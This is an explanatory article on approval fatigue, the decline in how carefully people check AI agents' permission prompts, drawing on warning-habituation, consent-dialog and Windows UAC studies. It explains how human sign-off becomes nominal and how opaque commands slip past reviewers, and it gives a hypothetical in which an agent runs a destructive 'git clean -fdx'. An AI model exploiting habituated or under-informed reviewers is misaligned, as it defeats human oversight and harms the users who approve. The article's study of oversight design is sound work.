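# Approval fatigue: how repeated confirmation prompts turn human sign-off into a reflex

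## What is approval fatigue?

Approval fatigue is the decline in how carefully a person checks an automated system's planned actions as they are asked to approve more and more of them. It has become a practical worry for the makers of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files and operating other software. Anthropic's account of its own agent, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), describes approval fatigue as the point where "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

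A developer might tell a coding agent to tidy up a software project. The agent first asks permission to run `git status`, which lists changed files and alters nothing. A box appears with the command and two buttons, and the developer reads it and clicks "allow". Over the next hour, the agent makes similar requests, such as to list a folder, run the tests or show the last change. The first forty requests are all harmless. The forty-first box has the same size, colour and buttons, but its command is `git clean -fdx`, which permanently deletes files that Git, the version-control program, does not track. The developer clicks "allow" and loses a week of notes.

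Each box is a *confirmation prompt*, which stops an automated action until a person allows or refuses it. In *per-action approval*, the person answers a prompt for each action. The *base rate* is the share of prompts for actions the person ought to refuse, here 1 in 41. The *catch rate* is the share of those bad actions that the person does refuse, here zero. With *n* prompts, a base rate *b* and a catch rate *c*, *n* × *b* × (1 − *c*) bad actions go ahead.

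The share of prompts that a person approves is a poor substitute for the catch rate. A perfect reviewer of this session would have approved 40 of the 41 prompts, or 97.6%, while someone who read nothing would have approved 100%. To measure the catch rate, an investigator has to know which requests were bad, and the easiest way to know is to plant some. A *seeded test prompt* describes an action that the person ought to refuse, and the system never carries it out, even if the person approves it. With approval fatigue, the catch rate falls as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of a coding agent in which the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

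### What the word "fatigue" covers

A falling catch rate has no single obvious cause, and the word "fatigue" doesn't specify one. Hospitals faced this problem earlier, when staff stopped responding to alarms. The review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* set out to harmonize definitions and found that many publications offered only loose descriptions, which mixed sensory overload, desensitization and distrust of the alarm system. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, similarly note that researchers conceive of doctors' fatigue with prescribing warnings in different ways, and that these differences affect what should be done about it.

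Writing on AI agents has inherited this confusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes users habituating to prompts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the problem to decision fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. At least four separate causes are involved, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

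*Habituation* is a decrease in response to a stimulus caused by repetition. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues stress in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* that it is involuntary and often unnoticed, because the nervous system filters out stimuli that have not led to anything relevant. The developer looks at the forty-first box but takes in less of it.

Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, gives this a mathematical form, meant to cover organisms as simple as a single-celled pond dweller. The organism estimates from noisy signals how threatening its surroundings are, and it responds with a strength equal to the probability that the threat exceeds some threshold:

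*y* = Φ((*x* − *ψ*) / *σ*)

Here *x* is the estimated threat level, *σ* the uncertainty of that estimate, *ψ* the threshold, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance from the threshold into a probability. If the estimate is one unit below the threshold and the uncertainty is 1, the response is about 0.16. If repetition then halves the uncertainty, the response falls to about 0.02. When the estimate is above the threshold, the same gain in certainty makes the response stronger, which psychologists call sensitization. Applied to permission prompts, the model implies that a user who has seen forty harmless prompts has forty pieces of evidence that prompts like these are safe. It is reasonable to infer that the next one is safe too, and the inference fails only because the forty-first prompt is of a different kind but looks like the others.

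A *habit* is a learned action that a cue sets off automatically. It forms when someone repeats the action after the cue and is satisfied with the result. Habituation requires no action, and Vance and colleagues place it at the stage of attention and habit at the later stage of behaviour. So the developer might see the words `git clean` clearly and still click before thinking about them, because clicking a box in that spot has let the work continue forty times in a row.

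Mental depletion is tiredness from deciding, and it is the only one of the four that is "fatigue" in the everyday sense. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models agent oversight this way, treating the reviewer's attention as a finite budget that every escalated action draws on. If depletion is the cause, the number of identical prompts should matter less than the total amount of deciding, and a developer who has spent the day on hard design choices should do badly at even the first prompt. Cognitive overload, which Ancker and colleagues describe as too much information with too little time, is similar, but it should ease as soon as the load drops, without sleep.

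A person may also decide not to read. Let *k* be the cost of reading a prompt, *d* the chance that reading exposes a bad action, and *L* the loss if the action runs. Reading pays when *b* × *d* × *L* is greater than *k*. Suppose reading takes ten seconds, exposes a bad command half the time, and a bad command costs five hours of repair. Reading then pays only if more than 1 prompt in 900 is bad. At 1 in 41 the developer ought to have read every box. At 1 in 5,000 the same developer would lose time by reading, and no amount of rest changes the sum. (The sum does change if someone else bears part of the loss, since the person at the keyboard may leave that part out.)

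Research on agents does not always distinguish tiredness from a deliberate choice to avoid prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who switch on a mode that allows every action, accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and classifies this as decision fatigue. But someone who weighs the risk against the interruptions and accepts it has made a choice, possibly a bad one. They may also have been tired, but that claim needs separate evidence.

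### Automation bias, and how to tell the explanations apart

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over other evidence. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* takes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, covers errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a machine's bad advice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the clinical version, in which a doctor accepts the system's guidance and stops looking for evidence to confirm it. A coding agent's request to run a command also acts as a recommendation. A developer who would never have typed `git clean -fdx` unprompted may approve it, assuming the agent has a reason to run it.

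Automation bias is an alternative to approval fatigue as an explanation for why people approve bad actions, and it can be at full strength on the first prompt. A low catch rate at the start of a session is therefore not evidence of fatigue, since only a decline counts. But automation bias can also grow with experience. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that people monitor less well when a system is highly reliable, so a long run of good suggestions could produce a decline that looks just like habituation.

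The five explanations predict different outcomes when circumstances change. The table lists what each one predicts, assuming it is the only cause.

| Explanation | After a rest | When the prompt looks different | When more of the requests are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention recovers in part, then fades faster than before | Attention returns, until the new look is familiar too | Little change while dangerous prompts look like harmless ones and no harm comes to light |
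| Habit | Little change | Little change, unless the old gesture stops working | Little change until clicking "allow" has had a bad result |
| Mental depletion | Strong recovery | No gain, and perhaps a loss if the new layout takes effort | No gain; hard decisions tire the person sooner |
| Deliberate choice | No change | No change, unless the new look marks out risky requests | More reading, once the person learns of the danger |
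| Automation bias | No change | No change, unless the prompt gives grounds for doubt | More refusals, once the person has seen the machine err |

The first row rests on well-established features of habituation, which Gershman lists: the response partly recovers after a pause, declines faster in each later round, and revives more for a new stimulus the more it differs from the old one. Recovery may also depend on where the person is. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* sets out a model in which part of the decline wears off with time and part is tied to the context, returning when the person is back in it. A developer who returns to the same terminal window the next morning should therefore regain less of the original response than one who sees the prompt somewhere else.

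The difference between habituation and habit is clearest in the middle column. Adding a red border to the old box should revive attention without interrupting the automatic click. Moving the button, or requiring the person to type the folder's name, should interrupt the click whether or not the person is paying more attention.

Most of the predictions in the last column depend on the person finding out that bad requests have become more common. The developer will discover the missing notes, but one who approves a command that copies a password to a stranger's server may never find out. The true base rate of bad requests can then rise a long way without changing how anyone reads the prompts.

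None of the five explanations covers a prompt that lacks the information a careful reader would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Even a rested and suspicious reader who studies every character of such a prompt has examined only its wording. The result is a *nominal approval*, which exists on the record but involved no real examination of the action. Fatigue produces many of these, and so do prompts that lack the necessary information, however alert the reader is.

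### Consent, exception and standing permission

These arrangements had names in aviation long before AI agents. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) distinguishes two ways for a pilot to supervise an automated aircraft. Under *management by consent*, the machine proposes an action and takes it only if the pilot agrees. The Airbus A320, for example, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under *management by exception*, the machine acts unless the pilot stops it, as when a flight management system flies a planned route and the pilot steps in only to change it. Billings liked management by consent because it keeps pilots involved, but insisted that the consent be informed. He also called for research on how to use it "without the consent becoming perfunctory".

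The obvious difference between consent and exception is that, if the operator does nothing, the action waits under consent but proceeds under exception. Consent would be safer with an inattentive operator if inattentive people left prompts unanswered. But an unanswered prompt holds up the work, so they click, usually on "allow".

Per-action approval is management by consent. *Blanket approval* is a standing permission that lets a whole class of actions, or all actions, run without a prompt. The person consents once, in advance, and after that has management by exception at best, and only if somebody is watching and can interrupt. An *automatic reviewer* is a model that checks each action and allows or blocks it in place of the person.

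Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers all of these. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users can write rules that pre-approve particular tools, or choose a bypass mode that runs nearly everything, though rules that forbid an action still apply. In auto mode, now the usual default for terminal sessions, a second model reviews actions and aims to block those that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to prompting the user.

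### What a sign-off is for

Human sign-off, given with one click on "allow", is supposed to stop bad actions and make the person who clicks responsible for the actions they approve. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the human's role in preventing unintended harm to aviation, and the role in authorizing consequential actions to the debate over autonomous weapons.

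Only the first job, catching mistakes, requires attention. If the catch rate falls to zero, the prompt stops nothing, but it still does its second job because the system records each click as an approval. The blog post *The Permission Prompt Is a UX Bug* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a case where every command has an explicit approval in the audit log and nobody evaluates any of them. After the notes disappear in the opening example, the log will correctly show that the developer authorized the deletion, but not whether anyone considered it.

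Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes a related problem in aviation, the "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an operator answers for a system without the authority to take every necessary control action. The developer can still refuse a command, but Olson also counts it as a loss of authority when a machine's reasoning is too complex for the operator to assess, and an opaque command puts the developer in that position. Automation bias can make matters worse by shifting the sense of responsibility to the machine. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* suggests that people who accept a machine's guidance may be handing it the decision, even though the decision is recorded as theirs.

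This gives organisations a reason to keep a prompt that no longer catches anything. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the burden of overseeing agents now falls almost entirely on users, and recording a click is an easy way to put it on them. A company could know that its reviewers approve everything and still want their names in the log in case of an accident.

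## How does attention to a repeated warning fade?

Most of what researchers know about habituation to on-screen messages comes from studies of security warnings, which appear when a browser suspects a website is fraudulent or an app wants access to private data. Researchers at Brigham Young University did much of this work. They scanned people's brains, tracked their eyes and recorded which apps they installed, and found that attention fell in every case. In records of everyday browser use, however, many people turned back when they saw a warning.

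### A stored model of the warning

Under Gershman's filtering model, a weaker response to a familiar signal can make sense. Vance and colleagues explain how the response weakens using dual-process theory, which Groves and Thompson proposed in 1970. The first time a person sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. The brain then compares the next warning with that model, automatically and without the person noticing. If the two are similar, the brain inhibits its response and relies on the model, so the person takes in less of what is on the screen. Attention returns if the two differ enough. Each further match strengthens and stabilizes the model. A day without warnings weakens it, because habituation is a form of learning and people forget.

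Vance summarizes the team's work in a university article: "Sometimes we remember something more than we actually see it." In the coding agent example, only the command in the forty-first box differs from what the developer remembers, and the developer has to read it to find out that it is new.

People cannot report a process they are unaware of, so Vance and colleagues looked for two measurable signs of it. One is *repetition suppression*, a drop in the brain's response to an image that a person sees repeatedly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects this drop through changes in blood oxygen, whose level rises and falls with nerve cell activity. The other is a drop in *fixations*, the brief pauses in which the eye rests on one spot. The group notes that people make fewer fixations on images they have seen before, even when they do not consciously recognize them.

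Researchers still disagree about what causes repetition suppression. One explanation is that nerve cells that have just responded need time before they can respond fully again. The other is that the brain predicts what is coming and responds less to an image it expected. Recent work suggests that both contribute. If the cells only need time, spacing prompts out should help, but if prediction is responsible, a prompt that arrives exactly when the user expects it may get a weak response even after a pause.

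### Five days in a scanner

Anderson, Vance and colleagues began with single-session experiments, including an fMRI study of 25 people, *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016). Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) report in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that, in the single-session scans, activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that. Cutting a session from forty prompts to ten would not prevent that first drop.

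A single session cannot show whether attention recovers overnight, so Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same time of day on five consecutive days, and tracked their eyes throughout. Each day, a participant saw 260 images for three seconds each. Eighty were fixed warnings, made up of 20 warnings shown four times each without change. Another 80 were changing warnings, made up of 20 more warnings shown once each with a warning symbol, with a red background, jiggling as they appeared, and zooming in. The remaining images showed ordinary software, and 20 of them were new every day. The researchers used these new images to separate habituation from tiredness, since a tired person should respond less even to images they have never seen.

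Both the scans and the eye tracking showed that responses to the warnings fell within each day and from one day to the next. The average number of fixations on a warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention to changing warnings fell more slowly. The group estimated that each repeat within a day reduced fixations by about 0.31 for a fixed warning and about 0.20 for a changing one.

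Attention recovered only partly overnight. Averaged over both kinds of warning, participants made about 0.25 fewer fixations with each repeat, or roughly 0.76 fewer over a day's three repeats. They regained about 0.37 by the next day's session, so roughly half of each day's loss carried over.

Changing a warning's appearance seems to slow the loss of attention but not to improve its recovery overnight. The researchers had expected attention to recover more overnight for changing warnings than for fixed ones, and to keep recovering well for longer, but neither the scans nor the eye tracking supported this. They had also predicted that recovery would shrink over the week, which held for eye movements but not for the scans.

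These falls are modest. On the fifth day, participants still looked at each three-second warning for about 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.3 on the first, although they were lying in a scanner and could not dismiss it. Vance and colleagues report that participants, whose task was to rate how severe each image was, gave a rating 99.8% of the time and rated the warnings as more severe than the ordinary software images. Fewer fixations also need not lead to a worse decision, because someone who has already decided to refuse may recognize the warning at a glance and do so. The study could not test this because participants had no decision to make in the scanner.

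### Three weeks of app permissions

In their second experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told students it had no connection with the research team. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to pick three apps from a list of ten, install them on their own phones and rank them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Some warnings included one of four alarming permissions, such as recording microphone audio at any time or charging purchases to the user's credit card. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of these four, quizzed them on the four permissions, and warned that they could lose course credit if they made too many risky choices.

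Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part for long enough to count. The warning always looked the same for 55 of them and changed each time for the other 47. The researchers introduced new variations every four days. The students saw an average of 4.74 warnings per weekday. Of the 7,248 warnings, 2,695 listed a risky permission, a base rate of 37%. The right answer to a risky permission was always to refuse, so what the researchers call adherence is a catch rate.

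Both groups began with a catch rate of 87%. By the end of the three weeks it was 55% for the fixed design and 76% for the changing one. (The university article about Vance and colleagues gives "nearly 80 percent" for the changing design, but 76% is the figure in the paper.)

The researchers fitted a model in which every warning shrinks the odds of refusal by a constant factor. For the fixed design, and leaving out the effect of rest, their estimates give

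ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 2.08 − 0.027*n*

where *p* is the probability that a student refuses a risky app and *n* is the number of warnings the student has seen so far. At the start, *p* is 89%. After 35 warnings, about halfway through, it is 76%, and after 71, the average total, it is 54%. For the changing design the coefficient is 0.012 instead of 0.027, so each warning did less than half as much damage. In neither case would anyone notice the effect of a single warning.

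A break helped here too. The odds of refusal were about twice as high when a risky warning came after a rest of a day or more, though the estimate is imprecise. As in the scanner study, responses to changing warnings recovered no better than responses to fixed ones. The experiment also did not support the prediction that recovery would shrink over time.

At the end of the experiment, students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7 and about the safe ones at 2.0. Yet those with the fixed design were installing nearly half of the risky apps, so ignorance of the risks does not explain the fall. Bad requests were not rare either, since they made up more than a third of the total. At that rate, reading is well worth the effort, unless the reader has come to believe that a bad request does no harm.

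Nothing happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned to treat the warnings as false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true for both groups, yet the catch rate stayed high with the changing design. Their reply explains the 21-point gap between the groups well. It does not explain the 11-point drop in the catch rate with the changing design, which could come from false alarms as easily as from habituation.

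### How habituation spreads to other notices

Security warnings are rare compared with routine notices, and software companies deliberately give the two a consistent look. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested whether people who get used to a routine notice also pay less attention to a security message they have never seen. They recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small box showed participants their score, and they had to click "continue" to move on. Half of the participants saw a security message, which seemed to come from the website on display, after the first picture, before any score boxes had appeared. The others saw it after the fifteenth picture, when they had already dismissed fourteen score boxes.

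The researchers showed each participant one of four security messages. A website's request for the user's location looked very much like the score box, and a request to install a browser extension looked fairly similar. The other two looked quite different. One asked about saving a program, and the other about opening a spreadsheet that contained macros, small embedded programs that attackers often exploit.

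Seeing fourteen harmless score boxes made people more likely to allow the location request that followed. About 46% allowed it, compared with about 25% when the request came first. For the browser extension, the share rose from about 25% to about 39%, though this result is less certain. The share did not rise measurably for the two messages that looked different.

To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. People responded to the duck at about the same speed whether it came early or late, but they answered the location request more than a second sooner when it came late. The results don't perfectly separate similar from dissimilar messages, however, because people also answered the question about saving a program about half a second sooner. Vance and colleagues treat that difference as no change, even though it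 is statistically significant.

Habit may also have contributed. Messages that look alike tend to work alike, so someone who has clicked "continue" fourteen times has also practised the movement. The researchers acknowledge that learning where and when to click could account for some of the speed. A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and one fMRI experiment in which habituation spread less when a warning either looked different from ordinary notices or required a different response. According to the paper, habituation may spread even when a person can consciously tell the two kinds of message apart.

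### What people did with real browser warnings

The belief that nobody reads warnings grew out of laboratory studies, but the laboratory itself may encourage people to click through. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews several of these studies. In one from 2006, 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through a browser warning without reading it, and only one person could later say what was in it. In a later study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task.

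Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by using data from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage records. In May and June 2013, they collected data on 25.4 million warnings that users could bypass. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect a computer, and phishing warnings concern sites meant to trick people into giving away their passwords. SSL warnings appear when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity. The table shows the share of warnings that users clicked through.

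| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, people turned back at most of the warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that users ignore them. But people can heed a warning without reading it, leaving a site simply because a full-page notice has appeared. Smaller choices give better evidence of reading. Firefox users who wanted to go past an SSL warning reached a second dialog, where a box to make the exception permanent was already ticked. They unticked it 21% of the time, so at least those users had noticed what it was for. Only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings led anyone to click "Help me understand".

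Chrome users clicked through the most common type of SSL warning faster and more often than a less common one, which Akhawe and Felt take as a sign of warning fatigue. The most common fault, a certificate from an issuer that the browser did not trust, accounted for 56% of the warnings. Users clicked through 82% of these, and about half of the clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates accounted for 18% of the warnings. Users clicked through 57% of these, and half of the clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Across all SSL warnings, 47% of the users who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left took up to 3.5 seconds.

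The pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits others. The researchers had too few warnings from most users to follow individuals over time, so they could not observe a person's attention falling. False alarms could account for much of the difference between kinds of warning. The list of sites behind the malware and phishing warnings was almost never wrong, while SSL warnings often came from harmless sites with a configuration error. People ignored SSL warnings more in both browsers, as they would if they were weighing the risk sensibly.

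Even the large gap between the browsers on SSL warnings may partly reflect how the warnings were counted. Firefox remembered an exception by default, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt describe a user who turns away from one faulty site and visits another nine times. Firefox would show two warnings and record a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would show ten and record 90% for the same behaviour. Chrome also did not let users bypass warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures left out cases where people might have been most careful. The researchers estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 points between the browsers. Seeing more warnings may also have worn down the attention of Chrome's users, but the data cannot show how much.

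Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018), in *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users during normal browsing. Just after users saw a real warning, the researchers asked them why they had heeded or ignored it. Users gave many reasons, which varied with context, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. A survey is likely to underestimate habituation, though, because people do not notice it and so cannot report it as a reason.

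The evidence therefore supports the claim that people examine a warning less carefully the more often they have seen it, but not the claim that nobody reads warnings. Even in an experiment that found a decline, the students with the fixed design still refused more than half of the risky apps after three weeks.

### From warnings to approvals

The findings about perception should apply to permission prompts with little change. The brain builds its model from whatever a person keeps seeing, regardless of whose action the message concerns. If seeing fourteen score boxes can weaken the response to a location request that only looks similar, seeing forty prompts for harmless commands should weaken a developer's response to the first dangerous one at least as much, because it appears in an identical box.

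Neither experiment shows how far the catch rate falls by the fortieth prompt of a working session. The students met fewer than five warnings a day, so 41 prompts would have taken them almost nine working days, with their attention partly recovering between days. A developer can get through 41 in an hour. The scanner experiment showed participants 160 warnings in about 15 minutes, but it measured eye movements and brain activity, not decisions.

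Akhawe and Felt found signs that technically skilled people are more likely to click through some warnings. Linux users clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and operating system is a rough measure of skill, but many people who supervise coding agents resemble the Linux users.

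A larger difference is that a security warning advises against something the user wants to do, whereas an agent's prompt asks the user to approve an action the agent has chosen. Automation bias would therefore have made people more careful in the warning studies, but it should make them less careful with agents. The students also knew what each app was for and had learned which four permissions to refuse, while an agent's prompt may lack the information needed to judge it.

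These differences may help explain why catch rates start at such different levels. The students began at 87%, while the people in Anthropic's test of a coding agent began at about 17%. Habituation during the session could explain why the rate later fell in Anthropic's test, but not why it started so low, though earlier sessions or similar notices in other software could have habituated people before the test began.

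## Why do people accept without reading?

Habituation can explain why people check less as prompts repeat, but some people accept even the first prompt without reading it. They may assume they have no real choice, or the designer may have made refusing harder than accepting. Reading may also take more effort than it saves. The evidence comes mainly from consent dialogs, in which software or a website asks permission to do something such as collect data, and from the prompts Windows shows before a program changes the system.

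### Dialogs that look like licence agreements

Most people who install software have clicked through an end-user licence agreement, a long legal text with an "accept" button underneath. Refusing usually means giving up the software, so people learn to accept. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested how the look of a consent dialog affects the answer. They showed a dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in twelve versions that varied three features.

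The more the dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more people accepted it. Polite wording and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary lowered acceptance. This contradicted findings in social psychology, and Böhme and Köpsell explain it by distinguishing two ways of answering. People who process a request systematically weigh its content, and politeness seems to have made them slightly more willing to agree. People who process it heuristically rely on a quick cue, such as whether the box looks like something they normally accept. Polite wording weakened that cue, which lowered acceptance more than politeness raised it among people who weighed the content.

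The researchers used response time and visits to the online help to tell the two kinds of answer apart. A very fast click is good evidence that someone did not read a long text, but a slow click is weaker evidence that they did, since they may have been looking at something else.

The paper's title suggests that licence agreements trained people to accept, but the experiment varied the dialogs, not people's past experience, and the researchers only presume that licence agreements are responsible. A dialog that looks like a licence could also lead someone to believe that refusing will lock them out. A clear statement that refusing is allowed should correct that belief, which may be mistaken, but do little to change a habit of clicking automatically. The effect of the button labels suggests that at least some people were responding to their wording.

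### Designs that steer people to "accept"

Companies that want consent can also make it the easiest answer. Soon after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, about 62% of popular European websites displayed a notice about cookies, the small files that sites store in a visitor's browser, often to track the visitor. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) examined 1,000 of these notices. About 86% offered at most a confirmation button that changed nothing, and 57% steered visitors towards accepting, for example by highlighting one button or ticking boxes in advance. The researchers argue that such notices make choices seem meaningless and encourage people to click whatever makes the notice go away.

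They then ran three experiments on a German shopping site with 82,890 visitors between November 2018 and March 2019. Steering visitors toward a choice had a large effect on how many accepted. When every kind of tracking was off by default, fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed all of it. Visitors were more likely to decline when a notice offered more choices.

The notices did not block the page, and visitors who ignored them and carried on shopping were not tracked. The 0.1% figure therefore does not mean that the other 99.9% considered tracking and rejected it. With pre-ticked boxes, the same lack of interest could lead to consent. In a follow-up survey, a common reason for consenting was the assumption that the site would not work otherwise. A licence-like dialog may also create this belief.

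Machuletz and Böhme (2020), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, provide better evidence that steering leads people to choices they do not want. In their experiment with 150 university students, some saw a highlighted "select all" button that accepted every use of cookies, regardless of which boxes they had ticked. These students agreed to more uses than the control group and were worse at recalling what they had agreed to. They also regretted their choice more often when the researchers reminded them of it. All the students had presumably seen many such dialogs before, so habit alone cannot explain the difference.

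The size of the steering effect depends on the method. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited people in the United States to install a browser extension that showed them cookie banners in six randomly assigned designs. Participants first visited websites the researchers had chosen, then browsed as usual for a week. The extension carried out their choices wherever it could, so their answers had real consequences.

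With a neutral banner, people accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% of the time in their own browsing. Hiding the "reject" option behind an extra click reduced rejections by 17.8% on the assigned sites and 9.4% in their own browsing. Putting "accept" at the top raised acceptance by at most 3.8%, and greying out the other buttons raised it by less than 2%. Extra effort therefore mattered more than appearance. The highlighted button may have worked so well on the students because it also saved them from ticking boxes.

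Steering cannot explain why 61% of people accepted under the neutral design. Habit might explain part of that figure, but so might preference, because some people want the features that depend on cookies or do not mind cookies. A cookie banner has no correct answer, so an acceptance rate cannot show how many people made a mistake.

Some people accept cookies by mistake. Participants' second most common response to cookie banners in their own browsing was to close them without choosing. About 52% believed that this rejected cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance. Even someone who reads the banner closely could get this wrong if it does not explain what closing it does.

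### Windows and the administrator prompt

User Account Control, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista, is closer to the permission prompts of coding agents. A program asks to change the system, and the user allows or refuses the change. Before Vista, most home users ran everything with full administrator rights, so malicious software had those rights too. Under User Account Control, even an administrator works with ordinary rights until a task needs more. Windows then dims the screen and shows a prompt on a separate "secure desktop", where other programs cannot display a fake one.

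In *User Account Control* (2008), Microsoft vice president Ben Fathi worried that Vista showed so many prompts that people were answering them out of habit. He reported that half of all sessions in Vista's first months included at least one prompt. Consumers with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original version and 91% after Service Pack 1, the first major update.

Even careful users would approve nearly everything if nearly all the requests were legitimate, so the approval rates do not show that people accept without reading. Users had often started the action themselves, and one complained of being asked whether they wanted "to do what I just told the computer to do".

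In a laboratory study that Fathi describes, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a Vista prompt, and some did not remember seeing one at all. Microsoft then tested new designs that highlighted verified publishers, showed where the file came from and worded the question more clearly, and 83% could explain the prompt. Part of the improvement may have come from novelty, but a gain of 70 percentage points suggests that many people had not understood the old prompt because it gave them too little information.

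Microsoft also decided to prompt less often. Its *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that Windows 7 would by default prompt when a program tried to change the system, but not when users changed Windows settings themselves. DeVaan defended the decision in *Update on UAC* in February 2009, writing that Microsoft's data showed prompts became much less useful as their number grew. Windows therefore had to show only the important ones, DeVaan argued, to avoid a reflex to "answer yes".

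Before choosing the default, Microsoft tested the quieter setting on one group of users and the Vista setting on another. People found prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which happened in 1 in 6.7 sessions with the Vista setting and 1 in 24 with the quieter one. The two groups had similar rates of malware infection.

The extra prompts therefore brought no measurable protection. People may have been approving everything, but DeVaan also notes that clever malware avoids actions that trigger a prompt, which would leave even an attentive user with nothing to refuse. DeVaan does not say how large the groups were, and infections may have been too rare for a difference to show.

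Readers of DeVaan's post objected that, under the new default, changing a Windows setting no longer caused a prompt, so a malicious program already on the computer could quietly turn User Account Control off. Many asked for a single extra prompt to cover that case. Their objection applies to any system that removes prompts by category, because a category of almost always harmless actions may include the one the user most needs to know about.

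Microsoft has since built a stricter option for Windows 11, called Administrator protection. Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) explains that attackers had exploited the exemptions that let some Windows programs gain administrator rights without asking. The new feature removes these exemptions and requires users to authorize every administrative task, ideally with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Microsoft warns that users may see more prompts as a result.

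The rollout has been slow. In 2025 Microsoft intended to turn the feature on by default "very soon", but by January 2026 had withdrawn it because of a reliability problem. The rollout is beginning with the feature off by default, according to the release notes for a Windows update, Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026). The feature is also off by default in the latest annual release, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026).

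A fingerprint proves that an authorized person was at the computer, but not that they read the prompt. Touching a sensor may interrupt the habit of clicking "yes", though with enough repetition it could become a habit too. Much of the feature's protection does not depend on whether the user pays attention. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* explains that Windows runs the approved task through a separate hidden account and withdraws the administrator rights when the task ends, which makes it harder for other programs to misuse an approval.

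### When reading costs more than it saves

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that accepting without reading is often the sensible choice, rather than a failure of the user or the design. Following security advice takes every user some effort every day, while only a few users suffer an attack in any year. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours recovering. That averages six minutes per user per year, so advice that takes more than about a second a day to follow uses more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

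Herley makes a similar estimate from real losses at the payment company PayPal, where fraud cost about $8.8 million a year, or roughly 13 cents for each of its 70 million active users. At the American minimum wage, 13 cents pays for about one minute of a user's time per year. Herley also found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever alerted a user to a real attack, which suggests that someone who clicked through every warning would have lost nothing.

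Herley compares the total cost of advice with the total harm it could prevent. The same comparison works for a single prompt. Reading it is worthwhile when *b* × *d* × *L* > *k*, the condition from the opening section, where *b* is the base rate of bad prompts, *d* is the chance that reading reveals the danger, *L* is the loss, and *k* is the cost of reading. Suppose a developer whose time is worth $60 an hour takes 20 seconds to read a prompt, which costs $0.33. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is bad and reading exposes the danger half the time, reading is worthwhile only when the loss would exceed about $667. Deleting a folder that the developer can restore in five minutes costs about $5, while leaking a customer database could cost far more than $667.

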